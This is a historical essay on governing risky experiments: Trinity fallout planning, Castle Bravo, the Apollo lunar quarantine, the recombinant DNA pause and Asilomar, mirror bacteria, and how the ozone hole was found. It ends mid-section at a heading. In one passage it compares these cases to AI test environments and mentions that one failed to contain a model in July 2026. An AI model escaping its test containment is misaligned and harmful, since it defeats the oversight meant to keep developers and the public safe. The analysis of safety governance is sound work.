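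On 7 May the project rehearsed by exploding 108 tons of ordinary explosive at the site. To see where radioactive material would go, technicians dissolved a used fuel slug from a reactor and ran the solution through tubes in the stack of explosives. Smaller experiments had suggested that 10% of the radioactivity would stay in the soil near the crater, but only 2% did. The rest rose as high as 15,000 feet and drifted away. Louis Hempelmann, who ran the laboratory's medical group, judged the risk from it slight. But the result could also have been a reason to worry, because the prediction was wrong by a factor of five for an explosion nearly 200 times smaller than Trinity. The finest dust also carried three times as much radioactivity as the coarser particles. The historian Janet Brodie thinks this should have raised alarms in a place known for windstorms. The National Security Archive (2024)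 draws on her work in its collection of declassified Trinity documents.

In June two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation. They estimated that a person there might receive 22 roentgens (R) of gamma radiation within hours, while Los Alamos allowed its own workers 0.1 R a day. They proposed covering the ground at the test site with crushed rock, concrete slurry and a film of oil to keep the dust down. Hirschfelder later recalled that "very few people believed us".

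James Nolan, Hempelmann's deputy, took a plan for monitoring and evacuation to Groves. Groves feared that an evacuation would attract reporters and asked whether Nolan was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to a newspaper owner known for sensational stories. He approved the plan only after Stafford Warren, the project's medical director, intervened. Nolan and Hempelmann then wrote their own assessment, which rated the danger to the towns lower than Hirschfelder and Magee had but accepted that it could be serious. Historians disagree about whether the two doctors were playing down the danger. Oppenheimer was more confident than any of them. About three weeks before the test, he wrote that "no community will be exposed to lethal or serious doses of radiation".

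### How much radiation would justify an evacuation

The planners had to choose the level of radiation at which they would move people, and they based it on the dose that would make somebody ill soon afterwards. Hempelmann and Nolan advised that 68 roentgens spread over two weeks would cause no permanent injury, and that a fatal dose would be at least ten times as large. They did not consider cancers that might appear decades later, which few people in their field were yet thinking about. They also counted only gamma rays from outside the body and ignored any dust that people breathed in or swallowed.

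| Who the limit was for | Limit | When the planners adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos workers on ordinary days | 0.1 R a day | Before the Trinity plans |
| People taking part in the test | 5 R at one exposure | June 1945 |
| The public: evacuate | 60–100 R in total | About a week before the test |
| The public: evacuate | 75 R over two weeks, or 15 R an hour at the peak | Two days before the test |

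A rancher who knew nothing about the bomb could therefore receive 15 times the radiation a project member was supposed to accept in one exposure. The final figure was also looser than the 10 R an hour at which Warren had earlier said he would begin to worry.

To prepare for an evacuation, Army agents searched the countryside within 40 miles of the test site and mapped everybody they could find. About 150 soldiers stood by with 140 vehicles and enough tents, food and water for 450 people for two days. Pairs of monitors would drive the roads with radiation meters and report to the physicist Joseph Hoffman, the only person with official authority to order an evacuation. Intelligence agents in towns up to 100 miles away would call for the troops if needed, and also carried instruments to record the blast in case of lawsuits.

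The army had two press releases ready, neither of which mentioned radioactive dust. One said that an ammunition dump had exploded. The other added that the dump had contained gas shells, which would explain why people had to leave home for a day.

### Fixing the date

Jack Hubbard, the project's meteorologist, needed winds that would carry the cloud away from towns and no rain after the explosion, since rain would wash the fallout down in a concentrated patch. He rated 18–21 July the best dates and 12–14 July the second best. The scheduling committee chose 16 July instead, because that was the earliest day the equipment could be ready.

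There was also pressure from abroad, because President Truman was due to negotiate with Stalin at a conference in Potsdam, near Berlin, starting on 16 July. Groves asked for a test on 14 July so that Truman would know whether he had the bomb. The test team wanted 17 July, but Oppenheimer told Groves that the 16th was possible, and Groves insisted on it.

A thunderstorm arrived on the night of the 15th. Firing in the rain at 4 a.m., as planned, would have heavily contaminated the surrounding country, while waiting for another day would have left Truman without an answer. Groves and Oppenheimer postponed the shot by 90 minutes, although more people would be awake to see it. In his final forecast, Hubbard called the weather "possible but not ideal". The Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, treats the postponement as giving up some security for safety and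 international politics.

Hubbard and the test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, then conferred by telephone with Oppenheimer and Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell. A single dissenting vote could have called off the test, according to Atomic Archive's *Countdown*, an excerpt from a Los Alamos history. Nobody dissented. On paper this was a strong safeguard, because stopping the test didn't require a majority. But all four worked for the project, none was a doctor responsible for fallout, and their superior had already fixed the day. The test could be delayed by 90 minutes, but apparently not by the two days needed to reach Hubbard's preferred dates.

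### Where the cloud went

The scientists thought a yield of 4,000 tons of TNT was most likely and made safety arrangements for up to 20,000. The official estimate of the actual yield is 21,000 tons, and the latest Los Alamos figure is 24,800.

Winds near the ground suggested that the cloud would drift northwest, so the chief monitors and most of the evacuation troops waited on that side. The main cloud went northeast. Monitors followed it out of radio range, and officials at the base camp told Washington that the danger was fading while monitors as far as 112 miles away were still measuring fallout. One of them, Arthur Breslow, had left his respirator behind and breathed through a slice of bread as he drove to find a working radio.

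At 8:30 a.m., three hours after the explosion, monitors measured about 20 R an hour in a gorge they named Hot Canyon, 20 miles northeast of the bomb. At 9:05 Hoffman recorded 15 R an hour a few miles east of the hamlet of Bingham. Both readings reached the peak limit set two days earlier. Projected doses around Bingham came to 90% of the permitted total, but the highest readings were in places the planners believed were uninhabited, and the levels were falling. Hoffman dismissed the evacuation troops at 1 p.m. That afternoon the recorder in the town of Carrizozo went off its scale, and officials again considered moving people, but stopped when the readings dropped.

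The next day Hempelmann and another doctor went to look at Hot Canyon and found a house about a mile away, where an elderly couple named Ratliff lived with their grandson. The army had missed them and the nearby Wilson family when it made its map. The doctors decided the radiation was by then too low to justify a hasty evacuation.

Hempelmann estimated that the Ratliffs received 47 R in the first two weeks. That was below the 75 R limit but about 33 times what a worker was allowed in the same period. The estimate left out whatever they swallowed. It rained on the night after the test, and the family drank rainwater that ran off their roof into a cistern.

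Medical staff and army agents visited the Ratliffs at least seven times in two years, always on a pretext. The CDC found no evidence that anybody tried to reduce the radiation ranchers continued to receive. The army bought 75 local cattle, many of which had burns on their backs from the dust. Hempelmann said in 1986 that a few people had probably received too much radiation, but that because neither they nor the project could prove it, "we just assumed we got away with it."

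Within a week of the test, Warren reported to Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" over a band almost 90 miles long and 30 miles wide. He recommended holding future tests where nobody lived within 150 miles. He was blunter in writing to Nolan, calling the test a narrow escape and saying that in a steady wind "we would have had a high mortality".

### What later studies found

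The harm has been hard to measure, partly because nobody checked at the time what people had inhaled or swallowed. The CDC review found that radiation in places open to the public had reached 10,000 times the level allowed today, but it could not determine how much people were harmed. It concluded that radioactive material taken into the body could have posed significant health risks, because ranchers depended on rainwater, home-grown vegetables and family dairy cows.

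In papers published in 2020, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute attributed an estimated 9.7% of thyroid cancers and 0.3% of all cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945 to the Trinity test. The thyroid concentrates radioactive iodine, one of the main products of fission. The researchers estimated that five counties would account for more than 70% of the extra cancers, but they described the uncertainty as great and said that nobody could give firm estimates.

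The newest study of where the dust went, *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2026), combined historical weather data with a model of how particles travel and found that Trinity fallout reached 46 states within ten days. The study maps deposits on the ground and leaves doses for later work, so it does not show that people in all 46 states received dangerous doses. Its findings agree with evidence from 1945, when fallout contaminated cardboard packaging and caused spots on Kodak film. A Kodak scientist traced the spots to an atomic explosion and kept the discovery secret until 1949.

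### Were the planners reckless?

Carr defends the planners on the grounds that they knew little about radiation, worked under severe time pressure, and still ran the test about as safely as anyone could have hoped. Soldiers were dying in the Pacific every day, and the project's leaders believed the bomb could shorten the war. The planners chose a remote site, waited for the rain to stop, and had monitors and trucks in place. By their own standard, the Ratliffs' dose was acceptable. Doses among the project's staff were generally lower. Maag and Rohrer report in the official history *Project Trinity, 1945-1946* (1982) that fewer than 6% of the participants and visitors received more than 2 R.

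Much of this is fair, and it would be wrong to judge the doctors by what scientists later learned about cancer. But Hempelmann said that "we were just damn lucky", and some of the failures had nothing to do with the limits of scientific knowledge. The planners relied on a map that left out some families. They had a cover story that would have allowed a discreet evacuation, but did not use it when readings reached the limit. The wartime defence also stopped applying in August 1945, when the government announced the bomb but still told the ranchers nothing.

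At Brookhaven and CERN, too, the laboratory that wanted the experiment organised the safety review, but outside physicists could read it and object. Secrecy removed that check at Trinity, so Hirschfelder and Magee could only appeal to superiors who wanted the test to go ahead. The precautions those superiors kept also suited them, such as monitoring, which produced evidence for use in court. Warning the public would have cost little, but it conflicted with secrecy, and nobody did it.

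### Castle Bravo

The government did not adopt Warren's 150-mile rule. Between 1951 and 1962 it set off 100 nuclear devices in the open air at a site in Nevada about 65 miles from Las Vegas. It tested its largest bombs in the Marshall Islands in the Pacific. On 1 March 1954 it exploded one of them, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll, little more than 100 miles west of Rongelap, where people were living.

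The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but Bravo produced 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). They had misjudged the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Natural lithium has two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction and treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, as almost inert. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into tritium and helium, in a reaction that releases another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more tritium to fuse than they had expected, and the additional neutrons split more of its uranium, which added to the fallout.

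The wind was the other problem. *The Bravo Accident*, a later account of the test, cites an unexpected shift in the winds as the cause, but it also reports that forecasters had downgraded the outlook to unfavourable at midnight. The task force responded by ordering its ships 50 miles further out to sea, then fired the bomb at dawn without moving the islanders. The military commander, General Percy Clarkson, had a civilian scientific director, Alvin Graves, who headed field testing at Los Alamos. The organisation that wanted the result was again judging the risk. It also documented its work carefully, partly to protect the government from legal claims, as Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) acknowledge in *Castle Bravo*, an official history.

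Fallout spread more than 330 miles downwind. Significant amounts fell on 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September. Kunkle and Ristvet, using a wider count, put the number of overexposed island residents at about 665. Radiation monitors did not land on Utirik, one of the atolls, until 3 March, and a destroyer evacuated its people the next day, three days after the explosion.

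Before the test, the government had declared a danger area of roughly 50,000 square nautical miles around its test sites. The Nuclear Museum places the Lucky Dragon inside it, but most accounts put the boat slightly beyond the eastern edge. A crew that obeyed the boundary could still be in danger, because the boundary depended on the same forecasts of yield and wind as the rest of the plan. Within weeks of the test, the government enlarged the area about eightfold.

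The people of Rongelap returned home in 1957 and left again in 1985, after reports in their own language showed that the atoll was still contaminated. The magazine journalist Andrew Daniels cites a projection that fallout might account for 55% of the cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

Bravo's fallout also became public. The Ratliffs had no way to learn what had landed on their roof, but the Lucky Dragon sailed home to Japan with a sick crew, and Japanese newspapers soon reported it. Protests spread around the world. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and they moved their testing underground. The testers had enlarged their danger area themselves, but it took pressure from outside the programme to end atmospheric testing.

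## Containing the first trials: Moon samples and recombinant DNA

Scientists can lock up a Moon rock or a flask of bacteria until they have studied it, which bomb testers could not do with fallout. Containment means putting physical or organisational barriers between a possibly dangerous thing and the world while people find out what it does. It doesn't require a good estimate of the danger, because scientists can start behind strong barriers and loosen the rules as evidence comes in. It does require a barrier that holds, tests that would detect the harm, and somebody with the power to refuse release.

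### The lunar quarantine

In 1960 the Space Science Board of the US National Academy of Sciences warned that samples from the Moon might carry living organisms. Most scientists thought this very unlikely, and NASA took little notice. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) uses the agency's files to trace what followed. NASA's first plan for receiving the samples, in February 1964, was a clean room about ten feet square, meant to protect the rocks from contamination on Earth.

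That July, health, agriculture and army officials met at the Academy to discuss "back contamination", the term for bringing alien organisms back to Earth. They feared that lunar microbes might cause disease, or might thrive in the Earth's milder conditions and crowd out native life. The Public Health Service had legal power to keep communicable diseases out of the country, and one of its officials, James Goddard, warned NASA that the astronauts would not be allowed back into the United States unless the agency changed its plans for recovering them.

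NASA then asked Congress to fund a Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston and got $8.1 million. George Mueller, who ran NASA's manned flights, told Congress in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in a hundred million. At a later hearing he said it was one in a billion. A tenfold change within months suggests that neither figure was based on much evidence.

The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, set up in 1966, included the Public Health Service, the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA. David Sencer, the head of what is now the CDC, chaired it. The regulators insisted on dropping the word "advisory" from its name, but in August 1967 they agreed to take no action affecting the lunar programme unless every agency on the committee recommended it, which gave NASA a veto. NASA promised to consult the committee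 before compromising containment, except when the safety of the mission required otherwise.

The committee's release rules were more careful. The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination's *Quarantine Schemes for Manned Lunar Missions* sets out in advance what would follow from each possible result. The crew would stay in isolation until about 21 days after their first exposure to lunar dust, then leave if healthy. If one of them fell ill, doctors would have to show that the illness was not infectious or that it came from Earth.

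For the rocks, technicians would expose animals, plants and cultures to lunar dust:

- If nothing grew and nothing sickened, the committee would recommend release.
- If an organism grew without doing harm, the laboratory had to establish whether it was a stray from Earth.
- If an animal or plant sickened, the laboratory would compare the effect with that of sterilised dust. The same harm from sterilised dust, with no organism present, would point to a chemical poison.

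If anything was still unexplained, a second, open-ended quarantine would begin, during which samples could leave only after sterilisation or for use behind another barrier. The weakness was that 21 days of observation could catch only diseases that appeared within that time. The plans also allowed doctors to send a seriously ill astronaut to hospital, which would have broken the quarantine in the case it was meant for.

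### Where the barrier failed

In late 1968, a NASA inspection team under John Hodge found 140 faults in the laboratory. During a full simulation in March 1969, every section had at least one break in containment. Sencer told NASA that the regulators could not certify the building without drastic changes, and he listed 22.

Hodge suggested testing the laboratory with the microbe that causes Q fever, which makes people ill for days but rarely kills. NASA's managers objected and the committee advised against it, since a leak could have incapacitated much of Houston. So nobody checked whether the building could contain a live germ. NASA's own staff certified that each area was ready, signing the last certificate less than 24 hours before the astronauts came down, and no inspector verified that the agency had made the changes. AI developers also have to ask whether the closed environments in which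 they test models can contain them, and one of those environments failed in July 2026.

The largest gap in the quarantine was the capsule's recovery from the Pacific. The Public Health Service had wanted the capsule kept sealed until it was behind the laboratory's barrier. NASA's recovery engineers replied that it was too heavy to lift safely with the crew inside, and astronaut Gus Grissom had already nearly drowned when an earlier capsule sank. They also rejected filters on the air vents, which they said would make the cabin too hot and raise carbon dioxide to dangerous levels within about ten minutes. Wolf Vishniac, the Academy's member of the committee, said that venting and opening the capsule at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless.

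The committee settled for having the crew vacuum up the dust and run the cabin air through filters on the way home. On 24 July 1969 the capsule splashed down in the open ocean, where it vented and was opened. Swimmers handed isolation suits in to the crew, sprayed the hatch with disinfectant and helped the crew into a raft. The crew later found salt water inside the suits, which suggests that the suits leaked.

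More barriers broke in Houston. According to NASA's official history, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a glove in the vacuum system ruptured on 1 August and sent two technicians into quarantine. Four days later a leak from an autoclave, a machine for sterilising equipment, exposed four more. *Space*, a Time report from that August, reported ten contamination alarms, most of them false, and 23 people in the crew's quarters.

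The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) judged the lunar quarantine a failure. Had the rocks contained lethal microbes, they would have infected the Earth in the Pacific and again in Houston. Scoles's *Cosmic luck* reports that the historian Dagomar Degroot reached the same conclusion in a study for the journal *Isis*, and found the breakdown worse than people had known. IFLScience quotes Degroot as writing that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". This is the reverse of the preparedness paradox, in which good preparation looks unnecessary because it prevented a disaster.

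### Why everyone accepted the gaps

President Kennedy had promised a landing by the end of the decade, and by April 1969 the launch was three months away. That month Sencer protested in writing that the plan for the capsule violated the idea of containment, but he accepted it for the first mission on condition that the crew follow strict cleaning procedures. Carter thinks Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who stopped the Moon landing. The committee delayed certificates and extracted concessions, but Vishniac wrote that Apollo was moving too fast for the committee to stop.

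The engineers had a real case, because they were protecting three people from a danger they understood. Mueller's figures allow a rough check of it. The world had about 3.6 billion people in 1969, so a one-in-a-billion chance of an organism that killed everybody equals 3.6 expected deaths, and the earlier figure gives 36. If hoisting a sealed capsule had added a 1 in 100 risk of losing the crew of three, that would have been 0.03 expected deaths. On NASA's own numbers, the sealed capsule was much the better choice, provided that the rest of the containment held. But the numbers were guesses, and the laboratory that would have received the crew leaked.

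The National Research Council found that many of the laboratory's staff saw little reason to put up with the inconvenience of quarantine, because they thought the Moon was obviously sterile and knew the open hatch had already left a gap. Many breaches went unreported. The Council recommended that a Mars programme not let managers overrule quarantine for operational convenience. In 2026, Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reported a proposal to put the next such laboratory on the Moon, so that a leak would not reach the Earth.

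Relaxing the precautions was the best-run part of the programme. The tests found no lunar life, the crew left on schedule, and the committee released the samples on 12 September 1969. The Apollo 12 crew wore respirators instead of full suits. In January 1970 the committee recommended ending quarantine for astronauts, but the Space Science Board kept it for Apollo 13, which was to land in highlands unlike the plains where the first two crews had landed. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* explains that after Apollo 13 failed to land, the requirement stayed for Apollo 14 because that crew would drill a deep sample, which might differ from the surface material already tested. NASA dropped the requirement in April 1971.

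### The pause on recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA with enzymes that leave matching loose ends, join pieces from different species, and insert the result into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. They usually used the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut, where they can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up a plan to put a tumour virus into *E. coli*. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that other scientists were asking for plasmids for similar experiments. On 26 July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The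 other would join DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Nobody could enforce the pause, yet scientists observed it universally, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the pause covered only two types of experiment and was due for review at an international meeting early the next year. The 11 people who signed the letter were also among the field's leaders, and they accepted the same delay they asked of others.

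About 150 scientists and some lawyers held that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They decided that most of the work should resume behind containment barriers. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, with stricter standards at the beginning. They called their risk estimates intuitive and expected to revise them both up and down.

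| Estimated risk | Physical barrier | Biological barrier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | None | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | The same, plus no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, and cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air | Existing strains, until safer ones are available | Copying purified DNA with a known, harmless function |
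| Moderate | The same, plus gloves, filters on vacuum lines, and lower air pressure inside than out | Strains and plasmids that multiply poorly outside the laboratory | Copying unidentified fragments of DNA from mammals |
| High | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, and treatment of air and waste | Strains and plasmids that rigorous tests have shown cannot spread outside | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to another drug |
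| Too high for now | None judged adequate | None judged adequate | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

Biologists, unlike NASA, could weaken the organism itself, by breeding bacteria unable to survive in nature and using plasmids that could not move to other hosts. At Asilomar they realised that these biological barriers could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

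A stronger barrier of one kind could also make up for a weaker one of the other. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, issued its guidelines in June 1976 with four physical levels, P1 to P4, and three grades of host, EK1 to EK3. Fragments of monkey or human DNA, which might contain hidden viruses, needed either P4 with an EK2 host or the less elaborate P3 with the safer EK3. For an EK2 host, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size would leave up to about ten that could preserve the DNA. Ten litres would leave up to about 100,000, which helps explain why the scientists at Asilomar deferred any experiment above ten litres whose product might be harmful.

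### Loosening the rules

NIH began with strict containment rules for recombinant DNA and then relaxed them. A revision that took effect in January 1979 greatly eased the requirements for the most common host, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. The National Library of Medicine's note in *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* attributes this to a growing realisation that inserting foreign DNA into K-12 did not create the hazards scientists had feared. NIH lowered containment again in January 1980. A later version of the rules, in NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions*, exempts most K-12 experiments and recommends only the lowest level of physical containment for them.

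Relaxing the guidelines took a lot of effort. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, estimated that the controversy took up a third to a half of his working time between 1976 and 1978. His *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes a joke telegram, supposedly from the Vatican, that celebrated the end of the struggle to revise them. Even when there is good evidence for relaxing a rule, someone has to defend each change in public.

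### Who judged, and what they left out

The scientists who wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments also wrote the rules for them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in NIH both funding and regulating the research. There was some reason to worry about how scientists would weigh the risk. At an earlier Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale had argued that people trying to control cancer should accept some danger, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

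The reply is that few others understood the experiments well enough to rank them by risk, and that the scientists had begun by stopping their own work. They also published their reasoning, which the Trinity planners did not, so Chargaff and others could criticize it. NIH held a public hearing before issuing the guidelines and added people from outside biology to its advisory committee in 1978. Adding them answers part of the complaint, though it happened more than two years after the first rules.

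The guidelines also had limited reach. They originally bound only research supported by NIH, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Other federal agencies then adopted them and could enforce them through their grants. Companies could choose whether to comply, even though the Asilomar organisers had warned that large-scale industrial use might cause serious problems.

*Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records two more fundamental comments. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer said that organisms would escape sooner or later and that nobody could then recall them, whereas a government could at least stop the production of a chemical such as DDT. The philosopher Daniel Callahan asked who should carry the burden of proof. He saw a moral obligation to do no harm, but none to do the research. The weakened strains reduced the risk Sinsheimer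 described, because organisms that escaped would not necessarily spread. Callahan's question had no technical answer. The guidelines settled it for each experiment by requiring scientists to do more before starting work that looked more dangerous.

The Asilomar statement deals only with accidental biological hazards. It does not cover biological weapons, or whether people should move genes between species or eventually alter human beings, although *A Controversy On Tape* shows that people were asking these questions at the time. The narrow agenda was practical because the participants could agree within days on which cabinet or bacterium an experiment required, but could not have settled the ethics of altering people that way. This is a weaker defence for leaving out weapons. The Soviet Union expanded a secret biological weapons programme in the 1970s and used genetic engineering in it. Safety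 rules for honest laboratories could not have prevented that, and public praise for Asilomar as a model makes the omission easy to forget.

### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, even under containment. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms, like left and right hands. Cells use only left-handed amino acids in their proteins and only right-handed sugars in their DNA, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while escaping much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check.

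Mirror bacteria, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to the recommendation reproduced by GMWatch. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to create them, as Callahan wanted, and rejects reliance on containment, the tool Asilomar relied on most. If one organism could spread through the whole biosphere, even a single escape would be unacceptable. Not creating the bacteria also means giving up the main benefit of containment, which is learning from the first specimen. Evidence of safety would have to come from theory and from mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

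The scientists had time to argue about this. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* says that making such an organism is not feasible now and that some scientists think it is more than ten years off. Some who signed the warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they believe nobody is now trying to create a mirror bacterium. Several American funders have said they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they fund should avoid enabling it. Like NIH's 1976 rules, these limits apply through grants and do not bind researchers who use private money.

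Experts disagree about going further. In a survey published in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (October 2025), 27% of the professionals who answered supported prohibiting research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering how to govern such research. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (April 2026) that mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and that it is too early for a broad moratorium on early-stage research. Mirror proteins could make useful drugs because they tend to last longer in the body, and too broad a ban could hold back that work.

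The disagreement is more about where to stop than about the bacterium itself. A cell needs thousands of working parts, and many of the early ones are useful and harmless alone. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life is growing, and that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American policy institute, recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria. It leaves regulation of the key enabling technologies until after further discussion, so for now, as in 1974, restraint depends on scientists choosing not to do the experiment.

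## Detecting harm early: how the ozone hole was found

Nobody could have contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. When two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs might destroy the ozone high above the Earth, industry had already released millions of tonnes of them. Scientists could still monitor the ozone layer and hope to notice damage in time to limit it. They noticed it mainly because a remote Antarctic station had been measuring ozone since long before anyone worried about CFCs.

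### The loss that scientists expected

Ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Scientists measure the amount overhead in Dobson units. One unit is enough ozone to make a layer 0.01 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure, so a typical 300 units would make a layer 3 millimetres thick.

The predicted loss of 1% a decade would remove only 3 of those 300 units in ten years. Ozone naturally varies by far more than that, and instruments drift, so it made sense to look where the natural variation was smallest. That meant an altitude of about 40 kilometres and, for the British researchers in Antarctica, the southern autumn, when ozone changes least from day to day. This was a good way to find a small change, but it drew attention away from the large one, which came in the southern spring and at a much lower altitude. By 1984, October ozone over the British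 station at Halley Bay had dropped from about 300 units to about 200.

### The Halley Bay record

The British began measuring ozone at Halley Bay for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. They used the Dobson spectrophotometer, an instrument from the 1920s that compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one of them strongly and the other weakly. Apart from scattering by the air, for which operators correct, the readings follow this equation:

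ln(I / I′) = ln(I₀ / I₀′) − (α − α′) × μ × X

I and I′ are the brightness at the ground of the wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly and weakly, and I₀ and I₀′ are their brightness above the atmosphere. α and α′ measure how strongly ozone absorbs each wavelength. μ is the length of the sunlight's slanting path through the ozone divided by the length of a vertical path, and X is the amount of ozone. Anything that dims both wavelengths equally, such as dirt on a lens, cancels out.

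As the Sun climbs, μ decreases, and plotting the left-hand side against μ gives a straight line. Extending the line to μ = 0, as if there were no atmosphere, gives ln(I₀ / I₀′). The operators could therefore calibrate the instrument from the Sun, instead of sending it away for perhaps two years to compare it with the world standard.

Jonathan Shanklin, who joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977, described his part in the discovery in an interview (Norton 1999, *Jon Shanklin*). He inherited about ten years of unprocessed ozone readings and spent much of his time finding mistakes in them. Typists had confused ones with sevens, and observers had recorded the time from the station's kitchen clock instead of universal time. For an open day in the late 1970s, he compared recent readings with older ones, expecting to reassure visitors that spray cans had done no harm, but the recent October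 values were lower.

Shanklin's senior colleague Joseph Farman was not convinced. Antarctic air warms at a different time each spring, which changes the October readings, so a few late springs could look like a loss of ozone. In January 1982 Shanklin took a new Dobson instrument to Halley and ran it beside the old one for two weeks. The hut had room for only one, so the new instrument stood outside at about −12°C. Once he had corrected the manufacturer's figures for how it responded to cold, the two instruments agreed.

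Over the next two years Shanklin worked through the backlog and found that October ozone was falling systematically. He trusted the calibration only to within about 10%, or 30 units. The predicted loss was 3 units a decade, so an error of that size could have hidden it for a century, but it could not explain a drop of 100 units.

### A letter to the wrong office

In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre in Virginia. He reported ozone values of about 200 units at Halley and asked whether satellites had confirmed them and whether the eruption of El Chichón in Mexico the year before might be responsible. As Bhartia and McPeters recount, Wallops replied that it had passed the letter to a colleague who worked on ozone. But Wallops measured ozone from the ground and with balloons and rockets. A team at the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland handled the satellite data,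 and there is no record that anyone told Goddard about the letter.

Goddard could not have answered yet anyway. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in 1978, carried two ultraviolet ozone instruments, but within a year dirt on their optics had made them unsuitable for tracking the small changes the models predicted. In about 1983 the team found a way to improve the record. But processing ran nearly nine months behind because computers were slow and there were no digital links to carry the data, so the team did not process the October 1983 measurements until June 1984.

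The new finding was the downward trend in ozone, which Shanklin could see because he had the old Halley readings. A single reading of 200 units was not surprising, since satellites had occasionally recorded values that low over Antarctica since 1970.

### Values outside the range

The satellite instruments measured sunlight that the atmosphere scattered back into space. Very different vertical distributions of ozone can produce almost the same measurement, so the processing program needed a plausible distribution to start from. It had 21 standard distributions, based largely on earlier balloon and ground measurements, with total ozone ranging from 200 to 650 units. The program flagged values far outside that range as unreliable. In the data for September and October 1983, it flagged many values over Antarctica.

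The team noticed this within hours and analysed it within days. They first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was years past its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. They then looked for a ground measurement. The World Ozone Data Centre in Canada published readings from around the world, including some from the American station at the South Pole, which the team had long trusted. The South Pole readings were normal, at about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite values.

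The South Pole readings were wrong because operators had read the wrong channels on the Dobson instrument. The station's scientists withdrew the figures in 1986. Halley's readings would have supported the satellite measurements, but the British had not sent them to the Canadian centre. The team at Goddard could not confirm that the loss was real until October 1984, when the South Pole station sent it new readings directly. In December the team submitted an abstract to a conference in Prague the following August.

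In November 1984, Shanklin wrote an internal paper on the falling October ozone values. Brian Gardiner, the third member of the British group, pressed for quick publication, while Farman wanted to check everything and offer an explanation. *Nature* published their paper on 16 May 1985. It suggested that chlorine from CFCs was responsible and that the extreme cold of the Antarctic spring contributed. In Prague, Bhartia and colleagues showed the first satellite map of the ozone loss, which covered the whole continent.

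### The story about NASA's software

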